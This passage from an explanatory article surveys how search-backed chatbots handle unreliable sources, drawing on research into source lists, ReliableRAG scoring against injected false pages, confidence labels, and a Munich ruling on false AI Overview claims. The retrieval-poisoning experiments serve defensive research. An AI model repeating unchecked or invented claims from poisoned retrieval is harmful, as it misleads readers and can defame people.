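Flagged sources were hard to detect from the answer alone, since web answers with flagged sources did not score significantly worse for readability or invented content than other web answers. Reviewers could identify these sources by checking them, but the project paid reviewers about €10 per answer, so a service could not afford to check every reply this way.

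### Who decides what is reliable

A developer could instead restrict searches to an approved list of sites. The Icelandic system's instructions included a list of trusted sites for the model to prefer. When Einarsson and colleagues ran the questions again with and without the list, 21% of citations went to listed sites with it and 12% without it. Sites outside the list are not necessarily unreliable, but a developer who wants the model to cite only listed sites would have to enforce the list in the search software.

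In the main test, web search never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the rerun, it unexpectedly cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The model and questions were the same, but the researchers collected the citations a few days apart and in a different format. Researchers may therefore learn little about one version of a system by auditing another.

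The case for an enforced list is strongest for a public service, because people expect the institution to vouch for its sources. A list could exclude the tabloid-style site for which reviewers flagged more than half of the citations. But it would give whoever maintains it editorial power. Reviewers flagged 27% of citations to a broadcaster that openly opposes the EU. Excluding it might improve the sourcing of facts, but a state-funded service would then be excluding an outlet from one side of a referendum campaign. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that people might see their reviewers, who specialise in EU affairs, as pro-EU.

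Choosing sites purely for reliability does not remove this problem. In the PolitiFact test, nearly 99% of the sources that OpenAI's search models cited were rated generally credible, but overall the sources leaned politically left. The researchers could not tell whether the models, the search software or the supply of reliable sources caused the lean.

Blocking or approving whole sites is also crude. Every time reviewers flagged the Icelandic news site Vísir as untrustworthy, the page was an opinion piece by a member of the public, not the newsroom's own work. Blocking Vísir would exclude its journalism along with the opinion pieces, and approving it would let both in. A list of known propaganda sites also misses propaganda published elsewhere, and a national list of approved sites might omit Port Ellery's county newspaper.

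Einarsson and colleagues recommend measuring and disclosing how trustworthy the cited sources are. They also discuss labels from independent experts, and controls that let users choose which sites a chatbot may search. These would give more people a say in which sources chatbots use, but the researchers did not test them.

### Scoring evidence before answering

A system can also judge each piece of evidence separately. Telling a model to rate its sources only slightly improves how well it distinguishes reliable sources from unreliable ones, so some researchers build the scoring into the software. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example.

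ReliableRAG first breaks each page into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. The county newspaper might yield "council, bought, ambulance" and the Courier "mayor, sold, ambulance". A language model considers whether the people and things in each statement exist and whether the relation between them is true, then rates its credibility from 0 to 10. The system combines this with the statement's relevance, which measures how closely its meaning matches the question:

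Reliability = 0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × credibility

One method keeps the highest-scoring statements and links them into chains that could answer the question. The model that writes the answer receives only these chains or, in another version, only the pages the statements came from.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three sets of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. For each question, they added a false page written by a language model. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, using the version that supplies only the chains:

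| Evidence | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine pages only | 49.9% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| False page added, no protection | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| False page added, low-scoring pages removed | 38.6% | 23.4% | 15.3% |
| False page added, ReliableRAG | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| False page added, ReliableRAG with ideal scores | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |

Removing whole pages with low scores was enough to undo much of the damage, and on HotpotQA the more elaborate method added less than two points. On the other two datasets, ReliableRAG did better with false pages present than the unprotected system did without them. Some of its advantage must therefore come from organising the evidence better, not from filtering out falsehoods.

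For the last row, the researchers gave every Wikipedia page the top score and every false page a score of 1. A real system could do that only if the false pages were already identified. The difference between the last row and the one above it shows how much worse the method performs when a model has to do the scoring.

The benchmarks also leave out the hardest cases, including breaking news and disputes between reputable sources. A model can recognise many facts from Wikipedia because they were in its training data, but it would have little basis for scoring either statement about Port Ellery's ambulance. It might even give a low score to a true report that a company has a new chief executive. ReliableRAG also scores statements before anyone asks a question, which is practical for a fixed collection but takes a lot of computation for the open web.

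### Telling readers how far to trust an answer

If these checks miss a false claim, the chatbot could still warn the reader. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings on 5,151 US adults who use AI at least monthly. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it appeared alone or with a confidence label or percentage, source icons, or source icons and a sentence about how far the sources agreed.

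Participants rated right answers only slightly more accurate than wrong ones, at an average of 3.78 out of 5 compared with 3.63. They also rated answers slightly more accurate when an indicator showed high rather than low confidence (3.77 compared with 3.62), with no sign that this effect depended on whether the answer was right. No type of indicator changed perceived accuracy significantly compared with the other types or with no indicator.

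The researchers assigned high and low confidence at random, so the indicators were unrelated to whether an answer was correct. Real indicators could help a little if the chatbot's confidence matched its accuracy, but otherwise a high rating would make a wrong answer more convincing. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust, but a wrong answer lowered trust more if it had been shown with high confidence.

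People also disagree about what confidence means. In interviews with eight AI users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer. That user would have less reason to check it, although a warning system should encourage checking.

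Warnings can also make people too cautious. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study that highlighted the uncertain parts of answers. People in that study relied less on wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones.

### What readers can do

Opening the source is the best-tested advice for readers. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on an AI's answer, though some still relied on it too much. Another study found that people engaged more with evidence when it appeared in a drop-down panel within the answer, so they didn't have to leave the page. But checking that a page supports the answer cannot reveal that the page itself is false, and opening more pages did not make people more accurate in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

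Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, in *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, also tested how the wording of a search changes the answer. They collected a week of Google results in January 2026 on the conspiracy theories that aircraft trails are a secret programme to change the weather and that "15-minute cities", a plan to put daily needs within a short distance of home, are a plot to control people. Searches that hinted at belief, such as "15 minute city segregation", produced notably different AI Overviews from neutral ones. Most overviews for these searches rejected the theories, though only briefly, but 12.5% of the overviews about 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

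These comparisons support asking questions without a false premise, but they do not show that people can follow this advice. Someone who believes the mayor sold the ambulance will not notice the false premise in "Why did the mayor sell it?" Even sceptical wording barely helps in a data void, because there is no reliable source for the chatbot to find.

Support for asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again comes mainly from expert advice, including Mike Caulfield's. Repeating the question corrected some failures in a test by Walters and colleagues, but a second check often failed in a test by Zhu and colleagues, where the search material was contaminated. A second look is therefore most likely to help when better evidence exists and the chatbot overlooked it.

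### Company policies and the Munich ruling

Google told The Conversation, which first published the article by Kasianenko and colleagues, that AI Overviews "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". This helps explain why a search phrased in a slanted way can return an answer with the same slant. Google also said that the vast majority of overviews are accurate, and that it uses mistakes to improve its systems and acts on them under its policies.

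Such repairs depend on somebody noticing the mistake. Google demoted problematic results about the chemtrail conspiracy theory after researchers criticised the company in 2015, and its AI overviews now rarely mention the theory. Kasianenko and colleagues take this as evidence that Google could take similar steps on newer subjects. They also encourage people to compare sources and search engines, but argue that companies remain responsible.

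On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I took a similar view, ruling that Google was directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews about two related publishers. The judgment (LG München I, 2026) bars Google from repeating several of these claims, including that one publisher lured customers into unwanted subscriptions and demanded money they had already paid. According to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, the searches behind these overviews included terms such as "scam". The overviews had confused the publishers with other companies, and none of the linked pages connected the publishers to those companies.

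PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's three reasons: the overviews used their own wording, they contained claims found in no source, and treating them like ordinary search results would leave victims without a legal remedy. Google can be fined up to €250,000 for each violation. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that the court also rejected Google's argument that users could check the results for themselves. The studies of clicks on search results show that few people do so.

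The ruling is a temporary injunction from a regional court, and Google announced in June that it would appeal. If higher courts uphold it, companies will have a stronger reason to check that the linked pages support an answer. They might also withdraw useful services. Techdirt suggests that Google could remove AI Overviews in Germany, but a chatbot company might have to leave the country because generated answers are its whole product.

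The case concerned invented connections, not an overview that accurately repeated a false page. If an overview repeated the Courier's story about the mayor, the claim would appear in a linked source, so one of the court's three reasons would no longer apply. A court would then have to decide whether rewording someone else's false claim is enough to make Google liable.
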